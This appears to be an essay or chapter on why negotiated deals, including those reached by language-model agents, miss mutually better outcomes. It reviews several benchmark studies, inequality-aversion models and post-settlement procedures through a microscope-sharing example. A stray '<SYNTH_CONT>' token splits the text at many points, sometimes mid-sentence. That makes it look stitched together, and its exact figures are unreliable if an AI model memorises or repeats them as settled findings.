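The most exact evidence comes from *Mind or Message?* (2026), in which Li, Chen and colleagues knew what every possible deal was worth to each side. They wrote 40 negotiations about job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation had five issues, with five possible outcomes per issue, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 packages, and a program identified the efficient ones. Each side had a private points table and a fallback worth 30% of the most it could get.

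Every negotiation had five issues and the same structure. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the sides could trade them. On the third, the sides wanted opposite outcomes and cared equally. On the fourth, they wanted the same outcome. The fifth mattered little to either side.

Agents from two families of language models negotiated each scenario four times. They swapped roles, and they either had to describe their priorities truthfully or were allowed to misrepresent them. They reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations (96.2%), after about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available.

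In 76.6% of the deals, the agents also missed the best outcome on the issue where both wanted the same thing, as if the two laboratories had serviced the microscope on Wednesday when both preferred Friday. Each agent's own table showed which outcome it liked best, and the other side had no reason to resist. People make this mistake too, but did so less often in Leigh Thompson's simulation.

Lying doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lost value. Truthful agents lost 19.5% of the joint value and agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

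### How much better is this than chance?

Li and colleagues compared the deals with a package drawn at random from those that both sides would accept over their fallbacks.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Missed the outcome both sides wanted | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents were clearly better than a random draw only on joint value, where they recovered just about 15% of what a random package loses. On the other two measures, they were statistically indistinguishable from random.

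The 0.7% figure makes the agents look worse than they were, because a package one step from the frontier on a minor issue counts as inefficient, just like a terrible one. The share of efficient packages also differs a lot between negotiations. In the microscope example, 21 of the 121 packages are efficient, so a random draw would pick an efficient one 17% of the time.

Joint value also needs a baseline. A random microscope package gives the two groups a combined 100 points on average, or 71% of the maximum, so an agent that scored 71% would have done no better than chance.

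### What do the agents get wrong about each other?

Li and colleagues gave transcripts of the finished negotiations to a language model and asked it what one of the negotiators wanted. When the model read from the other negotiator's perspective and could see that side's points, it correctly named the partner's most important issue 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates of the partner's fallback were off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. It was almost as confident when it was wrong about the top issue as when it was right.

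In another test, the model read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own stake in similar deals. Li and colleagues changed only the outsider's points. The model correctly named the partner's top issue 66.6% of the time when these points matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. The partner's words and offers were identical in both cases, so the model must have been using its own priorities to infer the partner's, which psychologists call projection. An agent that projects will overlook mutually beneficial trades for the same reason as a person with a fixed-pie bias.

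Other irrelevant changes had smaller effects. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and describing the partner as senior or junior didn't change it.

Projection can't explain all of the lost value. An agent that attributed its own preferred outcomes to its partner would have easily recognized the issue on which they agreed. Yet the outsider recognized it only about 35% of the time, whichever set of points it had. The model seems to have treated its partner as caring about the same issues but wanting the opposite outcome on each.

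It is also unclear how much these misunderstandings reduce joint value. Li and colleagues divided the negotiations into two halves by how accurately the model read the partner. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the less accurate half. The more accurate half also more often found the outcome both sides wanted, in 26.7% of deals compared with 18.8%. But a single model did all the reading after the deals had closed, so the comparison can't show whether a better understanding of the partner would have produced better deals.

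### Buyers and sellers in a simulated market

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers negotiate over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The same model played both sides. Each contract sets a price and other terms, such as the delivery time or the length of a lease, and each side's values are private. The agents had 20 rounds to agree. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of rounds.

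Efficiency is simpler to measure here than in the microscope example, because changing the price moves money between the two sides without changing the total. Suppose fast delivery is worth 10 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 4. A contract without it is dominated, because the two could add fast delivery, raise the price by 7 dollars and each be 3 dollars better off. Both sides can gain in this way whenever the other terms fall short of the largest joint value, so with one buyer and one seller, a deal is efficient only if it reaches that maximum. In the microscope example, "A takes everything" was efficient even though it produced only 100 of a possible 140 points.

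Liu and colleagues count a deal as on the frontier if it comes within 5 percentage points of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Average joint value ranged from 57% of the maximum for InternVL3-38B, an open-weight model, to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Some of this loss may come from poor matching of buyers and sellers rather than from the contract terms. In 120 of the tasks there are several buyers, several sellers or both, and the maximum is what the best-matched buyer and seller could achieve together. A deal between a different pair can therefore fall short even if its terms are the best possible for that pair.

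Many efficient deals were also lopsided. Liu and colleagues looked for deals that were near the frontier and split the gains no more unequally than about 72 to 28. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements met both criteria.

Some agreements were probably worse for one side than no deal at all. Gemini averaged 67% on the contracts it agreed to but 54% across all tasks, where a task scored zero if it ended without a deal or with one that left the buyer or seller worse off than walking away. Only 0.6% of its negotiations ran out of time, far too few to explain the drop. InternVL3-38B's average fell from 57% to 29%, although only 8.2% of its negotiations ran out of time. If so, an agreement between these agents doesn't establish that both sides prefer it to walking away.

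Agents negotiated somewhat better when they reasoned explicitly about the other side. Before each message, they wrote private notes estimating the opponent's limit price and tactics. Liu and colleagues removed these notes from one model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, and rated its negotiations on a 100-point scale that rewards quick deals with high and evenly shared gains. Its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. A more elaborate method simulated the opponent's replies, but on a smaller set of tasks it raised the score only from 24.5 to 25.9.

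### A more favorable result

Language models did much better in *PieArena*. In one of its scenarios, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiate terms such as salary, bonus, start date and location. Each of 13 models played both roles 20 times. For comparison, 23 pairs of business school students negotiating the same job offer achieved an average of 87.4% of the maximum joint value above the fallbacks.

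The table gives results for six of the models. In the assisted version, extra prompts had the model track what the other side seemed to want and plan its next moves.

| Model | Deals, plain version | Share of maximum value | Deals, assisted version | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 96.0% | 19 of 20 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 of 20 | 95.3% | 18 of 20 | 94.8% |
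| Grok-3 | 19 of 20 | 85.4% | 15 of 20 | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 20 | 80.0% | 20 of 20 | 90.3% |
| o4-mini-high | 19 of 20 | 78.0% | 20 of 20 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 of 20 | 75.4% | 12 of 20 | 86.0% |

Without assistance, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse. So language models don't always negotiate inefficiently, at least in this scenario.

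A model's agreement rate is a poor indicator of how efficient its deals are. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached a deal all 20 times, but one achieved 95.3% of the maximum value and the other 75.4%.

With assistance, no model did significantly worse than the students. However, the averages include only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash's deals improved from 75.4% to 86.0%, but it reached a deal in only 12 of 20 negotiations. If the other eight count as zero, its average falls to 51.6%. On the same basis, Grok-3's average falls from 81.1% to 72.2%. Counting failures as zero may be too harsh, since some of the missing deals could have failed over how the agents recorded the terms, but better deals are of little use if far fewer go through.

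Poor arithmetic could explain some of the differences between models, but the models that calculated more accurately didn't always produce more joint value. In *PieArena*'s other multi-issue negotiations, o4-mini-high calculated payoffs correctly 95.8% of the time and Grok-3 only 15.3% of the time, yet Grok-3 produced more joint value than o4-mini-high in the job offer negotiation.

The results look better here than in the study by Li and colleagues partly because a model had to complete this same job negotiation successfully before entering the test. Another reason is that *PieArena* reports joint value, which doesn't measure how many deals were efficient. In the microscope example, a package worth 76 to A and 56 to B has 94% of the maximum joint value, and so does a package worth 66 to each. Only the first is efficient, because the full trade dominates the second. The scale doesn't explain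 the better results, since it leaves out the value of the fallbacks, which makes any given loss look larger.

### Generous offers, balanced offers and greedy ones

The studies so far compare agents by how often they reach a deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* instead looks at how often others accept each offer, which is closer to what an acceptance model predicts.

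In this experiment, three players start with 10 chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player's values for the other colors are private and lie between 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns proposing trades, nine in total, and keep whatever their chips have gained in value. The researchers recruited 216 people to play in groups of three, then repeated the same games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, the payoff-maximizing programs mentioned earlier. Each Bayesian agent tracks the values the other players might have and rules out those that conflict with those players' answers.

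| Players | Typical offer | Response | Share of the maximum total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gives more chips than it asks for | Mostly accepted | 62% |
| People | Gives about as many chips as they ask for | In between | 59% |
| Bayesian agents | Gives fewer chips than it asks for | Often refused | 74% to 80% |

(The figures for GPT-4o and people are for games with three colors. The range for the Bayesian agents covers games with two, three and four colors.)

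People's offers looked fair, as an even split does, because they balanced the number of chips rather than their value. Such offers can miss trades that benefit both players. Suppose both players value a green chip at 50 cents, but one values a blue chip at 55 cents and the other at 90 cents. The first player would lose 5 cents by swapping one blue chip for one green chip, and so should refuse. But if the first player gave four blue chips for five green ones, that player would gain 30 cents and the other would gain $1.10. Players who propose only equal numbers of chips would not find this trade.

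GPT-4o, by contrast, made offers so generous that it often gained little or even lost money on them, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Generosity alone doesn't reduce the total gain, because what one player gives up another receives. The researchers instead attribute the inefficiency to GPT-4o committing its chips early, which left it unable to make better trades that appeared later.

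Refusals did little harm to the Bayesian agents because a refused offer used up only one of the nine turns and also revealed something about the other players' values. When the agent had two proposals, groups A and B likewise did better if it started with the full trade.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking acceptance. The Bayesian agents used a program written for this game, with built-in information about how the values were drawn, so they may have done well mainly because they calculated better. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the other language model in the experiment, achieved only 42% to 45% of the maximum. Both language models date from May 2024, and much stronger ones are now available.

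We also shouldn't expect any of these negotiators to reach 100%, because the maximum is calculated as if someone knew every player's values and could assign the chips accordingly. The researchers cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that no bargaining procedure can guarantee efficiency when people have private values and a reason to hide them. This also applies to the other tests with private values. But private values are a weaker excuse for missing an outcome that both sides want, since neither has to give anything up to get it.

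### Were any of these agents maximizing acceptance?

None of the agents in these four studies was built to propose the package with the highest predicted chance of acceptance by both sides. Each agent bargained for one side, usually with instructions to do well for it, and no neutral agent mediated. Their inefficient deals could have come from misreading priorities, making arithmetic mistakes or settling early. The results therefore don't show that agents choose worse deals because those deals look familiar or evenly split.

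GPT-4o in the chip game is the closest case. The researchers describe its approach as "acceptance-maximizing", but they infer this from its offers, and it had no acceptance model to use. It also won acceptance mainly by giving the other players more value. In the microscope example, by contrast, the even split gains acceptance while giving both groups less.

The studies do establish that a high agreement rate is no evidence of efficiency. Li and colleagues add that the loss is hard to notice, because the transcripts read like successful negotiations and a user's satisfaction rating wouldn't reveal it. They recommend judging such agents against the full set of possible agreements instead of by their acceptance rates. For that, a developer needs to know what each side would have gained from packages nobody proposed, which an acceptance log doesn't record.

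## Is an even split a mistake if both sides want it?

The points in the microscope example count only what a group gets from its own days, but the head of a group may also care how its points compare with the other group's. For someone who would rather have 50 points each than 60 for their own group and 120 for the other, the equal split is the better deal, and their accepting it is good evidence of what they want.

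Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, give this dislike of inequality an exact form. If a person gets x and the other side gets y, the person's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

α is the penalty for each point by which the person is behind, and β is the penalty for each point by which they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. A person with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other side. With a β of 1, they would throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make the other side lose $1.25.

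For the side offered 60, the deal 60/120 is worth 60 − 60α, which is less than 50 if α is above 1/6. The other side gets 120 − 60β, which is more than 50 for any β below 1. So if α is above 1/6, one side prefers 50/50 and the other prefers 60/120, and neither deal dominates the other in what the two people value. The same calculation gives a threshold for other pairs of deals:

| Equal deal | Alternative | The side with less prefers the equal deal if |
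|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/70 | α is above 1 |
| 50/50 | 60/120 | α is above 1/6 (about 0.17) |
| 50/50 | 60/240 | α is above 1/18 (about 0.06) |
| 45/45 | 46/75 | α is above 1/29 (about 0.03) |
| 50/50 | 70/70 | Never |

Many people may pass the 1/6 threshold. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Their weighted average for α is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. But the estimates vary widely. The unweighted median α is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates of α are zero or negative, which means those subjects did not mind being behind.

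Galeotti's pairs nearly always chose 60/120, which suggests that few of them disliked inequality enough to prefer 50/50. But the person offered 60 may have preferred 50/50 and accepted 60/120 to avoid ending with nothing. To someone with an α of 0.5, 60/120 is worth 30, which is less than the 50 from an even split but still better than nothing.

### Equal points, unequal days

The last row of the table matters most for groups A and B. Both sides get the same number of points at 50/50 and at 70/70, so neither penalty applies, and the full trade is worth 20 points more to each head whatever α and β are. Aversion to unequal points therefore can't justify keeping the even split when 70/70 is available, though it can justify turning down some other trades. For example, if B's head has an α of 0.467, the package that gives A 76 points and B 56 is worth only about 47 to B's head, less than the 50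 from the even split.

The heads could care about differences in days instead of differences in points. Suppose each head loses γ points for every day of difference between the groups, counted separately for each resource. The full trade has a difference of ten microscope days and ten technician days, so it is worth 70 − 20γ points to each head. If γ is above 1, both heads prefer the even split.

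Both sides could prefer an even split, and Fehr and Schmidt allow for this, since they say that what people treat as fair is an empirical question. Their model uses equal money as the fair outcome because laboratory subjects arrive as equals and get their roles at random. Two research groups have a history, so their heads may have other ideas of what is fair. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews how merit and luck affect the distributions people want. If group A won the grant that paid for the microscope, its head might consider even an equal division of days unfair.

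The first acceptance model, with a weight of 2 on evenness, can also describe people who value even days for their own sake. Its score can be written as

z = −2 + 0.04 × (points + 50e)

where e is visible evenness. If the quantity in brackets is what a head really values, the even split is worth 100 to each head and the full trade only 70. Acceptance now depends only on utility and rises with it, so the agent's proposal is efficient by the result proved earlier. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem doesn't apply either, since it concerns scores that depend on something other than utility. The predictions are the same as before, so no log of acceptances can settle whether evenness is something the heads value or something that misleads them.

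However, the same step would justify almost any proposal. If the groups accept last year's arrangement out of habit, we could say that they value continuity highly, and the agent's proposal would again count as efficient. We need evidence of that value other than the acceptance it is supposed to explain.

### Why people decline to improve a deal

Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, argue that rational people can have good reasons to keep an inefficient deal. In their simplified story, based partly on talks with a trade union negotiator, a union and a company agree on a salary of $4,700 and a bonus that starts after 3,300 widgets. An analyst who knows both sides' preferences then finds two deals that should be better for both. The managers clearly prefer one of them to the compromise, but they can't say exactly how much salary a widget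 is worth to them, and their discussion reaches no conclusion. The union reacts in much the same way, and the two sides keep the compromise.

Kersten and Noronha give several reasons for such behavior. Reopening the talks may put the existing agreement at risk, and further bargaining takes time that people could spend on other problems. People may not know their own trade-offs precisely enough to trust a small improvement, and they may care about things that the analyst left out. *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (Kersten and Mallory, 1998) adds that some of these concerns appear only during the talks. For example, a negotiator may not think to list compassion as a goal beforehand, but may act on it after meeting the other side.

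Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, looked for such reasons in data from INSPIRE, a website on which people negotiated anonymously over a contract for bicycle parts, with four issues and 180 possible packages. Users decided for themselves how much each issue mattered, and the website calculated points from their answers. If a pair reached an inefficient deal, the website showed them up to five efficient packages and invited them to continue. Of 528 people who reached a deal, 318 had an inefficient one, and only 66 of those (20.8%) tried to improve it. Of the people who tried, 26 still didn't choose an efficient package.

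As in the procedure Howard Raiffa recommended, nobody could end with fewer points than the first deal gave them. The risk of losing the agreement therefore can't explain why about four in five declined, unless they didn't believe this guarantee.

The evidence on time and effort is less clear. People with more time left before the deadline were no more likely to continue, but a distant deadline doesn't make anyone's time less valuable. Kersten and Mallory point out that someone in an experiment may just want to finish. But people who had made more offers were more likely to continue, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. Effort would also be a weaker excuse for groups A and B, because the agent does the searching and each head only has to answer one more question.

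Doubts about the point scores could have played a part. About 65% of those who declined rated the scores as extremely or very useful, so most hadn't dismissed them, but a person can find a score useful and still ignore a small difference in it. Precision hardly matters in the microscope example, where the full trade gives A five more microscope days and takes away five technician days. A gains as long as a microscope day is worth more to it than a technician day, whether the values are 7 and 3 or 6 and 4.

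The hardest explanation to test is that negotiators care about things the points don't measure. Teich, Korhonen, Wallenius and colleagues (2000), in *Conducting Dyadic Multiple Issue Negotiation Experiments*, suggest that people in experiments sometimes follow their own values instead of the points the experimenter assigned them. A deal could then look inefficient only because the researcher measured the wrong values. This is less likely with INSPIRE, where users set their own priorities, although they were still bargaining for an imaginary company. Cray and Kersten also tested whether people were more willing to continue with an opponent they considered friendly, and found no difference. They conclude that none of the existing explanations is fully convincing.

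Even when the points leave out something the groups really value, the even split need not be the better choice. Suppose A's students learn from the technician, so having no technician days would cost A 25 points, and B would likewise lose 25 points if it had no microscope days. The full trade is then worth 45 points to each group, and both heads are right to refuse it. But if they stop one swap earlier, each group keeps one day of the resource it values less and gets 66 points. The agent could have found this better trade if it had asked the heads why they refused the full one.

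Kersten and Mallory see a problem with accepting any explanation that people give afterwards, because an analyst can always add it to the list of issues and call the deal efficient, so that no deal is ever a mistake. An explanation is more credible if it also predicts what the person would do next. For example, a head who refuses the full trade because of the students should accept the package worth 66.

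### When acceptance is good evidence of welfare

An agent that proposes one package at a time never asks the heads which of two packages they prefer. In the first acceptance model, each head accepts the even split with probability 88% and the full trade with probability 69%. If we read these figures as shares of a large group of similar heads, at least 57% would accept whichever of the two packages the agent proposed, so we can't tell from their answers which one they prefer. The agent chooses the even split because of the 19% to 31% who would accept it but refuse the trade.

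Their refusals are hard to explain as a dislike of inequality. When a head refuses the full trade, each group gets 0 points instead of 70. No values of α and β make refusing sensible for someone who knows the points. The trade would be worse than nothing only if the head's dislike of uneven days were very strong, with γ above 3.5.

A false belief can produce the preference for the even split much more easily. If fixed-pie bias leads A's head to think that the full trade leaves B with 30 points, the trade seems worth 70 − 40β, which is less than 50 if β is above 0.5. According to Nunnari and Pozzi, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a β of 0.6 for 40% of people when they matched their model to earlier experiments. A head with that β would value the trade at 46. The head does care about the other group, but the belief is wrong, and the trade is better by the head's own standards. Fehr and Schmidt's evidence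 doesn't cover this case, because the people in the experiments they considered knew how everyone's payoffs worked.

People's choices can also depend on things that don't change what a deal is worth, such as the other deals on the list or who made the proposal. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare in such cases. Roughly, option A counts as better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is presented. If the person picks A over B under one presentation and B over A under another, neither counts as better. But an analyst can set aside a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options when making it.

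Under this rule, accepting the even split when it is the only deal offered is no evidence that it is better than the full trade. An analyst could also disregard a choice that A's head made in the belief that B would get only 30 points. But if a head who fully understands both deals still chooses the even split whenever both are available, the analyst has to count that choice, even if it seems strange to an outsider.

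An analyst could abuse this rule by dismissing any unwelcome choice as a misunderstanding, which would be as uninformative as accepting every after-the-fact explanation. The analyst should therefore decide what counts as a misunderstanding before seeing what people choose.

### An informed-choice test

An experiment could separate a real taste for even splits from a mistake by giving both heads all the facts:

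1. Show each head the even split and the full trade side by side, with the days and points that both groups would get.
2. Ask each head to state what each group gets under each deal, and correct any errors before going on.
3. Tell half of the pairs that the even split is their current agreement, and tell the other half that the full trade is.
4. Ask each head privately which deal they want. The pair switches only if both heads ask to.

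If either side refuses to switch, both keep the existing agreement, so fear of losing it shouldn't affect their answers. Step 3 separates a preference for one deal from a habit of keeping whatever is already in place.

If most heads choose the full trade from either starting point, they had been accepting the even split because they lacked information. The agent's acceptance model would then accurately predict what uninformed people accept but be a poor guide to what is good for them.

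If most heads choose the even split from either starting point, they value evenness, and the points didn't fully measure what they value. The agent would then be right to propose the even split. The experimenter could find out how much evenness is worth by adding money to the trade until people switch. A head with a γ of 1.5 values the trade at 40 points, so each group would need 10 more points, or 1,000 dollars at the earlier rate, to make the trade as good as the even split.

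If the heads would keep whichever deal they started with, they have shown no preference between the two, and their acceptance of the even split is weak evidence that they want it. A fourth possibility is that one head wants the trade and the other, fully informed, wants the even split. In that case the trade would not be better for both, and choosing between the deals would mean deciding whose wishes matter more.

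None of the experiments described here is quite this test. Galeotti's subjects saw both sides' payoffs, but they chose between sums of money, with no days to divide. INSPIRE users had to decide whether to resume negotiating, which is more work than picking one of two deals. Still, their reluctance suggests that many people may keep a worse deal even after someone offers them a better one.

Showing people the exact payoffs could also change what they care about. Herreiner and Puppe thought it might hinder joint gains by drawing attention to inequality. This shouldn't matter much when the choice is between 50/50 and 70/70, but it could if the better deal were 76/56. Some heads may also refuse to reveal their values, because the other group could use them in later negotiations.

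### Why consent still matters

Even if the test shows that the heads had been choosing the even split by mistake, they would still be entitled to refuse the full trade. They have to live with the arrangement, and they may know something about their laboratories that the points don't reflect. An agent that could override any refusal it judged to be a mistake would also override refusals when its own judgment was wrong.

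A person's acceptance is evidence that a deal is good for them, and it also gives permission for the deal to take effect. A false belief weakens the evidence and can also weaken the permission, especially if the agent knew about a better deal and didn't mention it.

Respect for consent therefore gives the agent a reason to tell people about better deals, but doesn't require it to propose the deal they are most likely to accept. The agent can propose the full trade first, explain what each group would gain, and offer the even split if either head refuses, which leaves both heads just as free to say no.

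## What happens if the agent may propose only efficient deals?

A developer could keep the acceptance model and forbid the agent to propose dominated packages. The agent would then choose the most acceptable of the 21 efficient ones. (This assumes that it knows each group's points, or can estimate them well enough to tell which packages are efficient.)

With the original weight of 2 on evenness, the agent's new proposal gives A all 10 microscope days and 4 of the technician days. It is worth 82 points to A and 42 to B, and both accept it with probability 54.9%. The mirror image, worth 42 to A and 82 to B, is just as likely to be accepted. Either way, one group gets 8 points less than it would from the even split.

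The agent chooses this package because a more even-looking split still raises predicted acceptance. With all the microscope days going to A, only the technician days can be made to look more even. Each technician day that moves from B to A, up to the fifth, adds 0.2 to both groups' scores for evenness and takes off an average of 0.08 for lost points. So the agent takes technician days from the group that values them more. It stops at four because the two groups' scores grow further apart, which lowers the product of their acceptance probabilities. But giving A five technician days, for a package worth 85/35, has almost the same chance of mutual acceptance (54.89%, compared with 54.91% for the winner), so a small error in the model could leave B with 7 fewer points.

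Adding a floor of 50 points for each group prevents this, because only the five efficient packages that dominate the even split remain. The one most likely to be accepted is worth 76/56 (or 56/76), with a 52.9% chance of acceptance. Compared with the even split, one group gains 26 points and the other gains 6. Estimates collected by Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that a typical dislike of being behind could still make this package worse than the even split for the group that gets 56.

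The agent also needs a fair way to choose between the mirror images, such as tossing a coin or alternating from month to month. Alternating gives each group an average of 66 points, still less than the 70 from the full trade. The full trade is the least acceptable of the five, so a developer who wants it must require something beyond efficiency and a floor, such as equal points. Chang's procedure of step-by-step improvements on the even split would also reach the full trade.

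### What a refusal costs

Both constraints make a deal less likely. Whether that matters depends on what happens after a refusal. If the agent can propose only once and a refusal leaves both groups with 0, the expected joint value of a proposal is the chance that both groups accept multiplied by the joint value of the package.

| What the agent maximizes | A's microscope and technician days | Points (A/B) | Both accept | Expected joint value |
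|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 5 and 5 | 50/50 | 77.6% | 77.6 |
| Acceptance, efficient packages only | 10 and 4 | 82/42 | 54.9% | 68.1 |
| Acceptance, efficient packages with at least 50 points each | 10 and 2 | 76/56 | 52.9% | 69.9 |
| Joint value | 10 and 0 | 70/70 | 47.6% | 66.6 |
| Expected joint value | 6 and 4 | 54/54 | 72.8% | 78.6 |

No efficient package has an expected joint value above 69.9, so under these conditions the constraints do more harm than good. The best proposal is one swap away from the even split and gives each group 54 points if accepted. The full trade dominates this deal, but proposing the full trade gives each group only 33.3 points on average, compared with 39.3 for proposing 54/54. Because 54/54 has the highest expected sum, no other single proposal would raise one group's average without lowering the other's.

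An agent can therefore be right to propose a dominated deal, but this depends on the groups doing much worse if the proposal is refused. Suppose each group would get 40 points without an agreement, and the acceptance probabilities stay the same. A refused proposal then yields 80 joint points, and the full trade has an expected joint value of 108.6, compared with 95.5 for the even split. The full trade now has the highest expected joint value of all 121 packages.

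The proposal also depends on the weight on evenness. With a weight of 1.2 instead of 2 and nothing to fall back on, an acceptance-maximizing agent still proposes the even split, because both groups accept it 59.1% of the time and the full trade only 47.6%. An agent that maximizes expected joint value proposes the full trade, because it yields 66.6 expected points and the even split yields 59.1. Evenness can still change this agent's proposal, but it has to make a bigger difference to acceptance than it does for the acceptance-maximizing agent.

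Like joint value itself, expected joint value puts both groups' points on one scale and ignores who gets them.

### Settle first, improve second

The agent can use the two-step procedure from Raiffa's *Post-settlement settlements*, in which the groups sign the even split before they consider the full trade. If they refuse the full trade, they still have the even split.

If the trade keeps its 47.6% chance of acceptance, the expected joint value is

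0.776 × (0.476 × 140 + 0.524 × 100) = 92.4

That is well above the 78.6 from the best single proposal. The calculation rests on two assumptions.

**The procedure assumes that the later offer doesn't change the first decision.** If the heads know that an improvement is coming, they may treat the first deal as a starting position and bargain harder over it. Suppose A's head insists on 6 microscope days and 5 technician days, worth 57/47. The efficient packages that are better for both then run from 79/49 to 63/73, instead of from 76/56 to 56/76, which favors A. Such bargaining could make the first deal harder to reach, but the procedure still beats the best single proposal as long as both groups sign the even split more than about 66% of the time.

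**A better fallback doesn't make the trade less acceptable.** This assumption is more doubtful. Someone who would accept the full trade to avoid getting nothing may refuse it when they already have 50 points. In the acceptance model, the full trade scores 0.8 and the even split 2. Suppose each head compares the two deals and switches with the probability that the logistic formula gives for the difference, −1.2. Each then switches 23.1% of the time, both switch only 5.4% of the time, and the expected joint value falls to 79.2.

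But a secure fallback could also make people more willing to switch. They lose nothing if the switch is rejected, and they can see both deals side by side. Galeotti's pairs, who could see all the payoffs, kept a dominated equal deal only about 4% of the time. If A and B switched 90% of the time, the expected joint value would be 105.5. Even if nobody switched, it would be 77.6, the same as if the agent proposed only the even split.

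The agent could also move from the even split to the full trade one swap at a time. If the acceptance probabilities are those of the original model and talks end at the first refusal, the expected joint value is 88.5. This is lower than if the agent proposed the full trade in one step, because each extra proposal gives the heads another chance to refuse.

If a refusal of the first proposal doesn't end the talks, the agent should also offer the full trade to groups that turned down the even split. This raises the expected joint value from 92.4 to 107.3, the same as proposing the full trade first and offering the even split if it is refused. So on these figures, signing the even split first is most useful when the groups might walk away after one refusal.

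### How often people take the improvement

A second step could often improve the deal. Kersten and Noronha cite an experiment in which only 10% of 90 pairs reached an efficient deal. But when the INSPIRE website offered people better packages, with their existing deal guaranteed as the minimum, about four in five declined to continue.

An even smaller share ended with an efficient deal. In Cray and Kersten's data, 40 of the 318 people who had started with an inefficient deal, or 12.6%, ended with an efficient one. Others may have improved their deal without making it efficient. If A and B accepted the full trade at that rate, settling first would have an expected joint value of 81.5, only about 3 points more than the best single proposal. Kersten and Mallory report a similar figure from an earlier count, in which 18% wished to continue, but that count covers part of the same period and so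 adds little independent evidence.

INSPIRE probably understates how many people would accept a single finished proposal, because its users had to resume negotiating and agree on one of several packages. The agent would present one package and ask each head for a yes or no. But INSPIRE users were negotiating for an imaginary company, and real laboratory heads may be more cautious about changing an arrangement they have already announced to their staff.

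Zulauf and Wagner (2023) tested a more automatic version in *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm*. People played a chocolate manufacturer and a large retailer who negotiated eight issues, such as prices and shelf space, with four options for each, giving 65,536 possible packages. An algorithm then tried to improve their agreement. It identified the side that was doing better relative to its maximum possible gain, then found the change that would help the other side with the smallest loss per point gained. It repeated this until the two sides' relative gains were about equal. If the result wasn't better for both, the original agreement stood.

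The algorithm greatly improved the overall results, and the more powerful side was likely to benefit most. But the algorithm's evaluation assumes that people will accept a new deal if and only if both sides gain, and most INSPIRE users didn't behave that way. The results are therefore better evidence of how much value people leave behind than of how much they would agree to recover. Zulauf and Wagner also note that negotiators are often reluctant to enter this second phase.

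The algorithm has one practical advantage, which the microscope agent could share. Each side reveals its priorities only to the program, and only after it has a deal. A head who fears that the other group would exploit this information may be more willing to reveal it this way. By contrast, Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a version in which the two parties ask each other whether they can improve the deal. Two heads who both believe in a fixed pie would probably answer no.

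### Offering several packages at once

People may respond better to a choice than to a single proposal. *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which negotiators opened with either one package or several that were worth the same to them. Recipients saw the choice as a more sincere attempt to reach an agreement, and negotiators who offered several packages got better outcomes for themselves. Joint outcomes were also higher, because a longer list was more likely to include a package that the recipient found attractive as a starting point.

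The effect on joint outcomes is less certain than the other effects. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) describes it as "largely mixed across studies".

A mediating agent has no points of its own, so it can't offer packages that are equally good for itself. It could instead show both heads three packages that are better for both than the even split, worth 76/56, 70/70 and 56/76, and ask each head privately to mark every one they would accept. Under the original acceptance model, the chances that both heads accept them are 52.9%, 47.6% and 52.9%, respectively. If each head's answers to the three packages were independent, the heads would agree to at least one of them 88% of the time.

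That is too optimistic, because the packages are similar. A head who refuses the full trade for being uneven will probably refuse the others for the same reason. Suppose instead that each head has some level of strictness that day and accepts every package whose predicted probability of acceptance is high enough to meet it. The chance that they agree on at least one package is then 63%, which is still clearly better than 52.9%. The gain comes from cases in which one head is strict and the other isn't, so only the package favoring the strict one succeeds.

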